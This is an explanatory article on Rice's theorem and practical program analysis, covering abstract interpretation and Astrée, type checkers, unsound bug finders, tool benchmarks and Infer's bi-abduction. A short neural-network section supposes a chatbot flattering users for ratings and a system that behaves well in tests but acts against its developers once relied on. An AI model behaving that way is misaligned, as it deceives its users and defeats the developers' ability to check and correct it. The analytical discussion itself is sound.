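# Rice's theorem, program analysis in practice, and the checking of trained neural networks

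## What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which questions algorithms can answer. Roughly, no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in 1953 in the paper *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*.

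Rice's theorem implies that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it will crash, leak a password or delete a file it should have left alone. But the theorem doesn't forbid all checking of programs, which programmers do every day. Compilers reject code that tries to multiply a number by a name. Software companies use static analysis, which means drawing conclusions about a program from its code without running it, to find errors before customers do. Researchers have even proved that an operating system correctly implements its design. All of this is consistent with the theorem, and exactly what the theorem forbids depends on its definitions.

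### The statement

A program here is a finite text in a language that can express any computation. Python and C qualify if we ignore the memory limits of real machines. Some programs finish and some run forever.

A semantic property of a program depends only on the program's behaviour, which means the outputs and outward actions that result from each input, and whether the program ever finishes. Behaviour doesn't include the running time or the method of calculation. So if two programs behave alike on every input, they have the same semantic properties. "Returns the square of its input" is a semantic property, while "contains an if-statement" is syntactic because it depends only on the program's text. Adding a pointless if-statement to a program changes its text without changing its behaviour.

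A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, a condition that is very easy to meet. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every case. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.

Rice's theorem does not apply to syntactic questions, which are about a program's text, but these are often not the questions we need answered. Suppose a company wants to keep out programs that delete customer files. It can search each program's text for the delete command, and the search will always finish and find the command if it is there. But the search would flag a harmless program that contains the command in a branch no run ever reaches, and it would pass a harmful program that assembles the command letter by letter while it runs.

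### The proof

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a paper on vetting the programs that AI assistants write, gives a compact version of the argument. Suppose a procedure D always determined correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then build a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If D's answer is "stops", G loops forever. If D's answer is "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D answers, so D is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct.

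Rice's theorem follows by reduction, which means showing that a solution to a new problem would also solve an old, unsolvable one. Take the property "performs a forbidden action", and suppose a checker could detect it infallibly. Pick any program `a` and any input `i`, and write this:

```
def t(x):
    run_sealed(a, i)
    forbidden_action()
```

The first line of `t` runs `a` on `i` in a sealed compartment, so nothing `a` does can affect the outside world. The second line performs the forbidden action, and `t` reaches it exactly when `a` stops on `i`. A checker that could judge `t` correctly from its text could therefore tell whether `a` stops on `i`. Since `a` and `i` were arbitrary, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. Pérez-Acle describes `t` as a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe, which is harmless exactly when the puzzle has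 no solution.

The argument about forbidden actions extends to any non-trivial semantic property. Consider a program that runs forever and does nothing else, and assume it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since a procedure that decides one decides the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program `b` has it. Let `t` be a program that runs `a` on `i`, sealed as before, and then behaves exactly like `b`. If `a` stops, `t` behaves like `b` and has the property. If `a` runs forever, `t` behaves like the program that does nothing and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. The encyclopedia article *Rice's theorem* uses a program that squares numbers as `b`, but one that calculates a monthly payroll would also work.

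### Four ways around it

Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Practical checking drops at least one of these conditions.

Even without a single procedure that works for every program, an engineer can study one program and prove something about it by whatever reasoning fits. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge relies on this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, despite Rice's theorem. CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Working this way is laborious, because a proof about one program may not help with the next.

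One can also keep a single procedure and cover fewer programs. If a language allows only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they begin, every program in it stops, so halting is trivially decidable (other questions about such programs can remain undecidable). If a system can be in only finitely many states, a tool can visit all of them, which engineers call model checking. Type systems restrict the program's text. A type checker for a language such as Java rejects any program that multiplies a number by a string, even if that line is in a branch that no run reaches. It tests a syntactic condition strict enough to guarantee the semantic property, and programmers accept that it sometimes rejects harmless code. A language can also require annotations in which the programmer explains why the code is correct, so that the machine only has to check the explanation.

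If we restrict time rather than programs, and ask only whether the forbidden action occurs within the first T steps, the question becomes decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and look. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about the first T steps must itself run for essentially T steps on some programs, so a limit of a trillion steps makes the check possible but still very slow.

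The third condition is that the checker always delivers an answer. A checker that may return "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. For some properties, a procedure can confirm one of the two definite answers. It can confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running the program until the action happens. No procedure can confirm every safe program, because a program that has run for a thousand steps without the action may still perform it on the next. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, even if it runs forever on some of the non-members. The set of programs that perform the forbidden action is therefore confirmable, while the set of programs that never perform it is not. For the requirement that a program eventually answer every request, neither the compliant programs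 nor the violators are confirmable, because a missing answer looks the same as a slow one.

Finally, a checker may err. Some tools err only towards caution. A sound analyser never declares a program free of an error that can occur in it, but it may raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur in any run. Other tools report only errors for which they have good evidence, and miss the rest. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A tool that flags every program as dangerous is sound but useless, and the theorem does not distinguish it from an excellent one.

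Rice's theorem does tell us a little about the exceptions. Suppose a checker always finishes, is right whenever it answers yes or no, and returns "don't know" on only finitely many programs. Someone could add a table of the correct answers for those programs, which would produce the perfect checker that Rice ruled out. So there must be infinitely many exceptions, and by the same argument, a checker that always answers yes or no must be wrong on infinitely many programs. But these may include almost no programs that anyone would want to run. Rice's theorem is about the worst case, the hardest instance in a class, and doesn't show how common such instances are in the code people write. Programs like `t` were constructed for the proof. CSER argues that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and Pérez-Acle, whose theorems are also about the worst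 case, found in simulations that the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical".

### A single program can be hard

It would be a mistake to conclude that particular programs are easy. In 1742 Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed what is now the Goldbach conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. So 4 is 2 + 2, and 20 is 3 + 17. Consider a program that Pérez-Acle uses as an example:

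```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
forbidden_action()
```

The program searches each even number in turn for two primes that add up to it, and misbehaves only if it reaches an even number with no such pair. It is therefore safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A schoolchild could carry out any one of its steps. Pérez-Acle tested it with limits from ten steps to a million, and it passed every time, but these tests don't settle whether it is safe.

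The conjecture is still open, and Tian and Yang (2 November 2026) describe it as unresolved in *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function*. Later that month, Gou, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions*, derived a formula for the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes, with each way weighted by the logarithms of its primes. The formula would settle the conjecture for all sufficiently large even numbers, but its derivation assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about averages of related functions. Even a proof without assumptions would leave a gap if it gave no explicit value for "sufficiently large". If it gave a small enough value, running the program up to that value would settle the remaining cases.

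Examples that depend on an open problem now go out of date quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the primes are distributed, is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers, which a program can test one number at a time. If the program performs a forbidden action on finding a violation, it is safe only if the hypothesis is true, so until recently nobody could have certified it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof fills roughly 17 million lines of code and that two organisations behind the proof-checking system Lean endorsed it the next day. The same program, unchanged, is now provably safe. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*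 (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved in the last few months by AI systems or by people who relied heavily on them.

The Goldbach program is hard to judge, but whether it is safe is decidable. If one procedure always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", one of them is right about the program, even though we don't know which. Undecidability arises only for infinite collections of programs.

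Still, the theorem bears indirectly on single programs. Suppose a formal proof system proved only true statements and contained a safety proof for every safe program. Then one could decide whether any program is safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs, because eventually either the program would take the forbidden action or a safety proof would turn up. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure, so every formal system that proves only true statements lacks a safety proof for some safe program. That program need not be enormous. Pérez-Acle shows that a correct rulebook n bits long, in which each approval rests on machine-checkable evidence, fails to approve some compliant program of about n bits.

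### Neural networks

People now ask whether Rice's theorem limits the checking of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a picture or a passage of text, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces the output. Programmers write the short code that does this arithmetic, but they don't write the weights, on which the network's behaviour depends. A large language model has billions of weights or more.

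Training sets them. The weights begin as random numbers. A training procedure runs the network on examples and computes a loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would respond to a small change in w, and shifts w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. This method is gradient descent, and training repeats the step many times. The result is a trained network, meaning one whose weights were set by an optimisation procedure.

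The loss measures behaviour only on the training examples. Two networks can do equally well on those examples and behave quite differently on other inputs. A network is misaligned if its behaviour serves ends other than those its developers intended. For instance, a chatbot trained to get high ratings from users might flatter them rather than inform them. A worse case would be a capable system that behaves well in every test and acts against its developers once they rely on it. Developers would like to rule this out by examining the network before they release it.

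"Never acts against its developers' intentions" looks like a non-trivial semantic property, but Rice's theorem does not rule out checking a particular network for it. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued roughly that the theorem does forbid such a check for superintelligent machines, in the paper to which CSER was replying. A particular program may be easy to check, like most of the code that people write for one another, or as hard to check as code written to defeat the checker. The weights of a trained network come from gradient descent, which is not designed to make them understandable or to hide anything.

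## How do analysers answer undecidable questions in practice?

No analyser can be right about every program, so the ones in use either raise some false alarms or miss some errors. The main technique for catching every error is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on simplified descriptions of its values, such as ranges, that include every value that could occur in a real run. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the theory in 1977.

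### Counting to ten with ranges

Here is a loop that counts from 0 to 10:

```
x = 0
while x < 10:
    x = x + 1
```

This program has only one run, so we could watch it, but real programs read inputs and have far too many runs to watch. An analyser therefore works out a range that contains every value `x` can have when a run reaches the `while` line.

That range starts as [0, 0]. The value 0 passes the test, the body adds 1, and `x` comes back to the `while` line as 1. The analyser merges the old and new values into [0, 1]. A second pass through the body turns [0, 1] into [1, 2], and merging this with the starting value gives [0, 2]. After ten passes the range is [0, 10]. An eleventh pass changes nothing, because the test cuts [0, 10] down to [0, 9], the body turns that into [1, 10], and merging in the starting value gives [0, 10] again. The analyser can now stop, because the range covers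 the starting value and every value the body can produce from values in the range.

If the loop counted to a billion, this would take a billion passes, and if it had no limit, the range would grow forever. The analyser forces an end with a step called widening, which replaces a bound with infinity if it has moved from one pass to the next. In the example, the upper bound moves from 0 to 1, so the range becomes [0, ∞). One more pass confirms that the loop body produces no value outside this range.

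This range is correct but crude, and an analyser that stopped here would warn that `x` might become too large for the machine to store. Narrowing recovers some of the lost precision by analysing the loop once more from the crude range and keeping the smaller result. The test cuts [0, ∞) to [0, 9], the body gives [1, 10], and including the starting value, 0, makes the range [0, 10]. After the loop, `x` lies in that range and has failed the test `x < 10`, so it must be 10.

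With widening, the analysis finishes even on programs that run forever. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the ranges may contain values that no run produces. If the range of a divisor excludes zero, the division is safe; otherwise the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false.

### Where false alarms come from

Suppose `x` lies between 0 and 10, and the program continues like this:

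```
y = x
z = x - y
w = 1 / (z + 1)
```

In every run `z` is 0 and the program divides by 1. But an analyser that tracks only each variable's range gives `y` the range [0, 10]. It subtracts the largest `y` from the smallest `x` to get −10, and the smallest `y` from the largest `x` to get 10. So `z` gets the range [−10, 10] and the divisor gets [−9, 11]. Because the divisor's range includes zero, the analyser raises an alarm about a division by zero that can't happen.

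The ranges record how large `x` and `y` can be, but not that they are equal. One richer description, called an octagon, also stores limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. After `y = x`, it contains x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0. Together these force `z` to be 0, so the analyser no longer raises the alarm.

The extra precision makes the analysis slower. The running time with octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, so nobody can track every pair in a program with thousands of them. Someone has to choose which relations to track, and the right choice depends on the kind of program.

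### Astrée and the Airbus A340

Astrée is a sound analyser for C programs. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building it in November 2001. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer* (École Normale Supérieure), two years later it proved automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC and produced no false alarms. The team then extended Astrée to the A380, and Airbus France began using it operationally at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft's first flight.

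A run-time error here is an operation that C leaves undefined or that goes wrong on the machine in use, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large to store. The rules of C already supply the specification, a precise statement of the property to check, so nobody had to write one. Aviation also has a formal reason to want soundness, because the avionics standard DO-333, which Chapman quotes in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, counts a method as formal analysis only if it is sound.

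Analysers rarely achieve zero false alarms. General-purpose ones typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of the basic operations in a C program, and specialised ones on less than 10%, according to figures from École Normale Supérieure. Even a 1% rate would leave an engineer with 1,000 false alarms to investigate in a program with 100,000 such operations. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) estimates that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to deal with.

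The team got to zero false alarms by designing Astrée for a limited family of programs, including the A340 program, that software generates from control engineers' diagrams. Each one reads its sensors, computes its outputs, waits for the next clock tick and starts again. None of them uses recursion, in which a function calls itself, or dynamic memory, which a program requests while it runs. Because the programs have no recursion, Astrée can treat every function call as if the function's code stood in its place. Users also supply some facts about the surroundings, such as the ranges of certain sensor readings and the longest time the system can operate.

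To find out what to track, the team started with a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm was false. They traced alarms backwards through the code until they found the information the analysis had lost, then added a description that could express it. One addition often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. Their starting analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. By the 2003 paper, they had cut these to 11, or 3 on some versions of the program.

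Some of the lost facts were simple, such as that a counter of outside events rises at most once per clock tick. With ranges alone, Astrée could not rule out that these counters would overflow. Flight time is limited, so relating the counters to the clock bounds them, and the team added a description that does this. The octagons also had to be fitted to the code. Astrée grouped this program's variables into about 2,600 small octagons with four variables each on average, and only 400 of them improved the result.

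The digital filters took more mathematics. A digital filter smooths a stream of readings. At each tick it computes a new output X′ from its last two outputs, X and Y, and a new input t:

X′ = aX − bY + t

Take a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, leave out the input, and let X and Y start between −1 and 1. Range arithmetic allows the next output to reach 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2, the one after that 4.0, and the next about 7.5. The ranges grow without limit, although the real outputs die away. As in the example with `z`, the ranges treat X and Y as unrelated. The team tracked this quantity instead:

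Q = X² − aXY + bY²

At the next tick X′ takes the place of X, and X takes the place of Y. Substituting these into the formula with t = 0 gives a new Q that is exactly b times the old one. Since b is less than 1, Q then shrinks at every tick. If the input never exceeds T in size, √Q is at most √b·√Q + T after one tick, so once √Q is within T/(1 − √b), it stays there. When a² is less than 4b, the points with Q below a given limit fill an ellipse, so a limit on Q also limits X. For inputs between −1 and 1, and outputs that start inside the ellipse, X stays within about 14 of zero. This ignores rounding errors, which Astrée takes into account. Describing values this way removed a large group of alarms from flight control code, though it is of little use for payroll software.

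Airbus engineers could later do some of the fitting themselves. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe a control program of about 200,000 lines that took six hours to analyse. The first run gave 467 alarms, and adjusting the settings left 327. Many of these came from one function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the case they examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had merged all the positions in the table and lost this fact. They instructed it to analyse each position separately, and the count fell to 11. At least one of these alarms was genuine, because the code converted a number in a way that the C standard leaves to the compiler. They eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

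The method works much less well outside its family of programs. In *AstréeA*, Miné describes a version for avionics programs of more than 1.5 million lines, in which about a dozen threads share memory. The analysis has to cover every order in which the threads might interrupt one another. The first prototype raised tens of thousands of alarms, and further specialisation reduced this to about a thousand.

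Even a complete proof covers only the properties that the tool checks. Souyris and Delmas warn that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. Software that turned an aircraft left whenever the pilot steered right could still be free of run-time errors. Astrée also checks assertions, which are conditions that programmers write into the code, but someone has to think of those conditions first. The proof also no longer applies if a sensor delivers values outside the range that the user supplied.

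### Type checkers

The Astrée team could not ask Airbus to change its code, so they had to change the analyser. A type checker leaves more work to the programmer, who has to change any code it rejects. A type, such as "whole number" or "text", is another simplified description of values, usually coarser than a range. The check is quick enough to run every time the programmer compiles the code.

In the language Kotlin, the type `String?` means a piece of text or `null`, which stands for no value at all. A program that asks for the length of `null` would fail, and the type checker prevents this. Consider a function that returns the length of a name, if there is one:

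```
fun nameLength(name: String?, hasName: Boolean): Int {
    if (hasName) return name.length
    return 0
}
```

Suppose the rest of the program sets `hasName` to true only when it also passes a non-null `name`. Then the function never fails, but Kotlin still rejects it. The checker examines the function separately from its callers, and nothing inside the function connects `hasName` with `name`. If the programmer writes `if (name != null)` instead, Kotlin accepts the function, because the test rules out `null` in that branch.

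Type-system designers keep trying to reject fewer correct programs. *Who doesn't want unsound type systems?* (2018) describes how unsound type systems first attracted users by accepting many more correct programs. The designers of Kotlin and Ceylon then used analysis of tests like `name != null` to accept some of those programs without giving up soundness.

Rejecting a correct program is a false alarm. In the example above, the programmer can resolve it with one line, which is easy because they are still writing the code. Resolving the same alarm in finished, certified flight software would be much more expensive.

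### Bug finders that give up soundness

In 2002, Coverity began selling a bug finder that looks for violations of common programming rules but does not try to prove programs free of errors. One rule is that code that acquires a lock, to stop other parts of the program from changing the same data, must later release it. The tool follows paths through the code and reports a path that acquires a lock without releasing it.

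*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, written in December 2009, describes a tool whose makers wanted to find as many errors as possible and accepted missing the rest. If a construct caused too many false alarms or made the analysis too complicated, the tool could ignore it, or even skip a whole function or file. Its makers could therefore handle the easy cases first and extend the tool when that proved useful.

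Once more than about 30% of the reports were false, customers began to ignore the tool and dismiss true reports as well. So the company aimed for less than 20% on its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred reducing false alarms to finding more bugs. For years it even dropped checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. The tool could find these errors without much difficulty, but many users couldn't understand the explanations.

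Missed errors cause fewer complaints because users rarely learn of them. A mistake in the makers' early research tool caused it to ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Still, the commercial product had about 700 customers by the end of 2009, and some of the errors it found were serious. In the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix computers, a programmer had written `geteuid == 0` instead of `geteuid() == 0`. Without the parentheses, the program compared the function's memory address with zero, rather than the user's ID number. The mistake let any local user take full control of the machine. An engineer had written the check that found it as a quick exercise while learning the analyser.

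By 2015 deliberate unsoundness was so common that a group of researchers named it "soundiness". Their paper, *In Defense of Soundiness*, says they know of no sound whole-program analyser that works on industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language. Astrée is hardly a counterexample, since it handles only a restricted part of C.

They attribute this to a few language features that are very hard to cover. JavaScript's `eval` command, for example, runs text as code. The program may assemble that text while it runs, so a sound analyser would often have to allow for almost any behaviour after an `eval`. It would then raise alarms nearly everywhere, and tracking so many possibilities would make it slow. Most analysers instead treat `eval` as if it did nothing unless they can work out the text in advance, even though few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` completely.

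The manifesto calls such tools "soundy". A soundy analyser covers every possible behaviour of most language features but, by design, omits some behaviours of a few. The researchers defend this as good engineering for bug-finding tools and ask their colleagues to state plainly which behaviours a tool leaves out. They also point to TypeScript, whose type system is unsound but which they consider very useful for large projects.

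### How many bugs do the tools find?

Recent measurements suggest that popular tools miss most security vulnerabilities, even in code whose programmers were not trying to hide anything. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements, which covers 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of code from 1,116 open-source C and C++ projects. It tests CodeQL, which stores a program as a database and searches it with queries; Infer, which combines short summaries of a program's procedures; and Semgrep, which mainly matches patterns in the text. A version counted as flagged if the tool raised at least one relevant warning in the files that the repair changed.

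| Tool and release | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer 1.1 (2021) | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer 1.2 (2024) | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer 1.3 (2026) | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The 2026 release of CodeQL gave no warnings about the relevant files in 79% of the vulnerable versions. It may also have missed many of the vulnerabilities in the other 21%, because it gave just as many warnings about the repaired versions, and a warning about the vulnerability should disappear after the repair. Newer releases of CodeQL flag more code, but they don't distinguish vulnerable from repaired code any better. Only Infer 1.2 was noticeably better than chance at this. Some warnings about repaired code may point to other, real bugs.

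Tang and colleagues found that genuine misses occurred either because no rule described the defect or because the code never reached the analysis. Semgrep reported success on every run, although in 79% of cases its logs showed that it had failed to read some code or had run out of time. These failures have little to do with undecidability, since engineers can write a missing rule or fix the part of the tool that reads code.

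Other studies report similar results. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the CodeQL Ecosystem*, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) used a stricter test, counting a warning only if it named a similar kind of weakness, appeared near the repaired lines and vanished after the repair. Recent CodeQL releases had an accuracy of about 2% for C and C++ and 22% for JavaScript, with little improvement over the years. In *QLCoder* (2025), a paper on generating CodeQL queries automatically, CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) records more misses than false alarms in 1.5 million test runs on artificial Java code.

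In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six tools on 320 real vulnerabilities in programs written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors by design. Each tool missed more than 90% of them. In a separate check of 25 projects, more than 80% of the warnings from four of the tools were false. Prusti had the lowest false-alarm rate, 15%, but it gave only 20 warnings in total. These rates are shares of warnings, so they aren't comparable with the 10% to 20% of operations that the Astrée team quotes for general tools.

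These figures probably make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. The 320 Rust vulnerabilities fall into 84 types, and no tool in the study covers more than 18 types. Lists of known vulnerabilities also leave out bugs that a tool caught before release, so a project that uses CodeQL well adds only the bugs that CodeQL missed. A tool with a high miss rate can still find many bugs in code that nobody has checked before. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) reports on defects that CodeQL found in open-source embedded software.

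## Why does analysis scale to very large programs?

Astrée analyses a function's code again at every call, which was practical for the A340's flight control software. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes analysing a much larger program, the code behind Facebook's website, which has more than 100 million lines and which programmers change thousands of times a day. Analysers for programs of this size examine each function only once or a few times, store a short description of it, and reuse that description wherever the program calls the function.

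### Summaries instead of paths

Suppose a procedure called `find` makes ten yes-or-no tests, one after another, and then returns either a customer's record or `null`. Each test can go either way, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through `find`. A program that calls it three times in a row has 1,024³ paths, which is more than a billion.

The caller depends only on what `find` returns. An analyser can follow the 1,024 paths once and record that the result is either a record or `null`. This is a procedure summary, a short description of what a procedure requires and does, which the analyser uses in place of the procedure's code. Each of the three calls now has two possible results, so the caller has 2³ = 8 cases. The analyser examines 1,024 + 8 = 1,032 cases instead of 1,073,741,824.

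Merging paths where they meet, as in the range analysis of the counting loop, also prevents this explosion, though it loses some precision. But an analyser that merges paths still repeats work if it re-enters a procedure at every call. In a program with 20 procedures, each of which calls the next one twice, an analyser that starts at the top visits the second procedure twice, the third four times and the last 524,288 times, for a total of 1,048,575 visits. An analyser that starts at the bottom and stores a summary of each procedure makes only 20 visits.

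An analysis is compositional if it computes the result for a whole program from separate results for its parts. Its running time can then be close to the sum of the times for the individual procedures, and many processors can share the work. After a change, the analyser only has to reanalyse the procedures that changed and those that depend on them.

Summaries help only if they are short. A procedure that behaves differently for every combination of 30 on-off settings could need a summary with 2³⁰ cases, again more than a billion. To keep a summary short, the analyser has to leave out whatever doesn't matter for the property it checks, and the procedure has to be simple enough to describe briefly.

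### Describing one piece of memory

A summary usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the code starts, and a postcondition, which then holds if the code finishes. Programmers write them in braces around the code:

{x ≥ 0} y = x + 1 {y ≥ 1}

If x is at least 0 before this line runs, y is at least 1 afterwards. In a summary about memory errors, the precondition must also be enough to prevent those errors.

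Pointers make such summaries much harder to write. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell, and x ↦ 5 means that the cell at address x contains 5. Suppose that x ↦ 5 and y ↦ 5, and the program stores 6 in the cell at x. The cell at y now contains 6 if x and y are aliases, meaning that they hold the same address, and still contains 5 otherwise. In a program with a thousand pointers, one store could affect the analyser's results for all of them.

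Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a connective for this problem. The formula P * Q, read "P and separately Q", means that the memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. So x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 5 means that x and y point to different cells, each holding 5. If the program then stores 6 through x, only the first cell changes, so only the first part of the formula has to change, giving x ↦ 6 * y ↦ 5.

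The frame rule extends this from single stores to whole procedures:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P * R} C {Q * R}

Here C is a piece of code, and R, the frame, describes memory that C doesn't touch. C also must not assign to any variable that appears in R. The rule is valid because, in separation logic, {P} C {Q} requires P to cover every existing cell that C uses. The cells in R are separate from those in P, so C leaves them unchanged. A summary can therefore describe the two or three cells that a procedure uses and leave out the millions of others in the program.

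### Inferring the summary

Someone still has to find the preconditions. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) describes a tool called SpaceInvader that could prove that device drivers of up to 10,000 lines used pointers safely, but people had to supply the preconditions, and the tool analysed each program as a whole. Its makers sometimes studied a program for days or weeks before they could run it.

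Bi-abduction infers the preconditions automatically. Let A be what the analyser knows at some point in the code, and G what the next statement or call needs. The analyser looks for a missing part M and an untouched remainder F such that

A * M implies G * F

It adds M to the precondition of the procedure it is analysing, and carries F past the statement unchanged, as the frame rule permits.

Here is O'Hearn's example as a C procedure, which links two nodes into a circle. Each node is a single cell containing a pointer to the next node:

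```
void link(node *x, node *y) {
    x->next = y;
    y->next = x;
}
```

The analyser begins with no assumptions about memory. In the table, x ↦ – means that x points to an existing cell with any contents.

| Statement | Known before (A) | Needed (G) | Missing (M) | Untouched (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x->next = y` | nothing | x ↦ – | x ↦ – | nothing |
| `y->next = x` | x ↦ y | y ↦ – | y ↦ – | x ↦ y |

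The two missing parts form the precondition. The effect of the second statement, together with the untouched remainder, gives the postcondition:

{x ↦ – * y ↦ –} link(x, y) {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}

This precondition is slightly stricter than necessary because it requires x and y to be different nodes, and the code would also run without error if they were the same node.

Now suppose another procedure creates two nodes and links one of them to a node that it receives from its caller. Assume that `new_node` always succeeds and returns a node whose pointer is null:

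```
void start(node *y) {
    node *x = new_node();
    node *z = new_node();
    link(x, y);
}
```

Before the call to `link`, the analyser has derived x ↦ null * z ↦ null. The summary of `link` requires x ↦ – * y ↦ –, so the missing part is y ↦ –, which becomes the precondition of `start`. The untouched remainder is z ↦ null. When `start` finishes, no variable leads to the node z any more, so the program can never free that memory. The analyser can report this leak without analysing `link` again. It can also report an error if a caller passes `null` as `y`, because that contradicts y ↦ –.

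Loops need an extra step. Consider a procedure that frees every node of a list. On the first pass through the loop, the analyser finds that one node must exist, on the second pass two, and so on forever. The analyser stops this by replacing "two linked nodes" with "a list of some length", much as widening replaced a growing bound with infinity. For a precondition, this replacement is only a guess, so the analyser runs a second analysis that starts from the guess and drops it if an error could occur. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues defend the guess in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (2011), arguing that few programs handle lists of two or three nodes safely but fail on four or five.

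One test of the method covered three million lines of the Linux kernel, which contained 143,768 procedures. With a limit of one second per procedure, the analysis took 2 hours and 40 minutes on one processor core and found a usable summary for 60% of the procedures. It had no summary for the other 40%, whereas a whole-program analysis might produce nothing useful after reaching code that it can't describe.

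### Facebook's experience

Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn founded a company to sell Infer, a tool based on bi-abduction. Facebook, now Meta, bought the company in 2013. By the time of the 2019 paper, Facebook's programmers had fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer reported.

Infer found an error in the encryption library OpenSSL that shows why summaries matter. The code called `X509_gmtime_adj` to obtain a date and then read the date's length, but that procedure sometimes returns null, and reading the length then fails. The null comes from a procedure several calls further down, and Infer's explanation of the error has 61 steps. An analyser that looked at each procedure in isolation would have missed it. When Distefano and colleagues examined fixes for null pointers, data races and security problems in 2017, more than half involved several procedures.

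Facebook built a second tool, Zoncolan, for the code behind its website. It traces text that an attacker could control to places where that text would be dangerous. In one example, a page builds the address of a form from a member number. An attacker could replace the number with `../../users/delete_user/`, so that submitting the form would delete the user's account. Zoncolan's summary of a procedure may record only that the procedure returns attacker-controlled text if its argument contains such text. Zoncolan analyses all 100 million lines of the website's code in less than 30 minutes on a 24-core server.

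Distefano and colleagues report that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the known severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers working for rewards. They also knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan missed even though it had a rule for them.

Speed also affected whether developers used the results. At first Facebook ran Infer every night on its whole Android app, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to developers. The developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false. Then Facebook began to run Infer on each change and post its warnings during code review, when colleagues read the change before it goes into the program. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same.

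Developers said that warnings about old code interrupted their work, made them recall something else, and often concerned code they had never worked on. During review, they were already thinking about the code in question. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and warnings about new code may be easier to fix. But both uses ran the same analysis, so a false-alarm rate cannot explain the difference between them.

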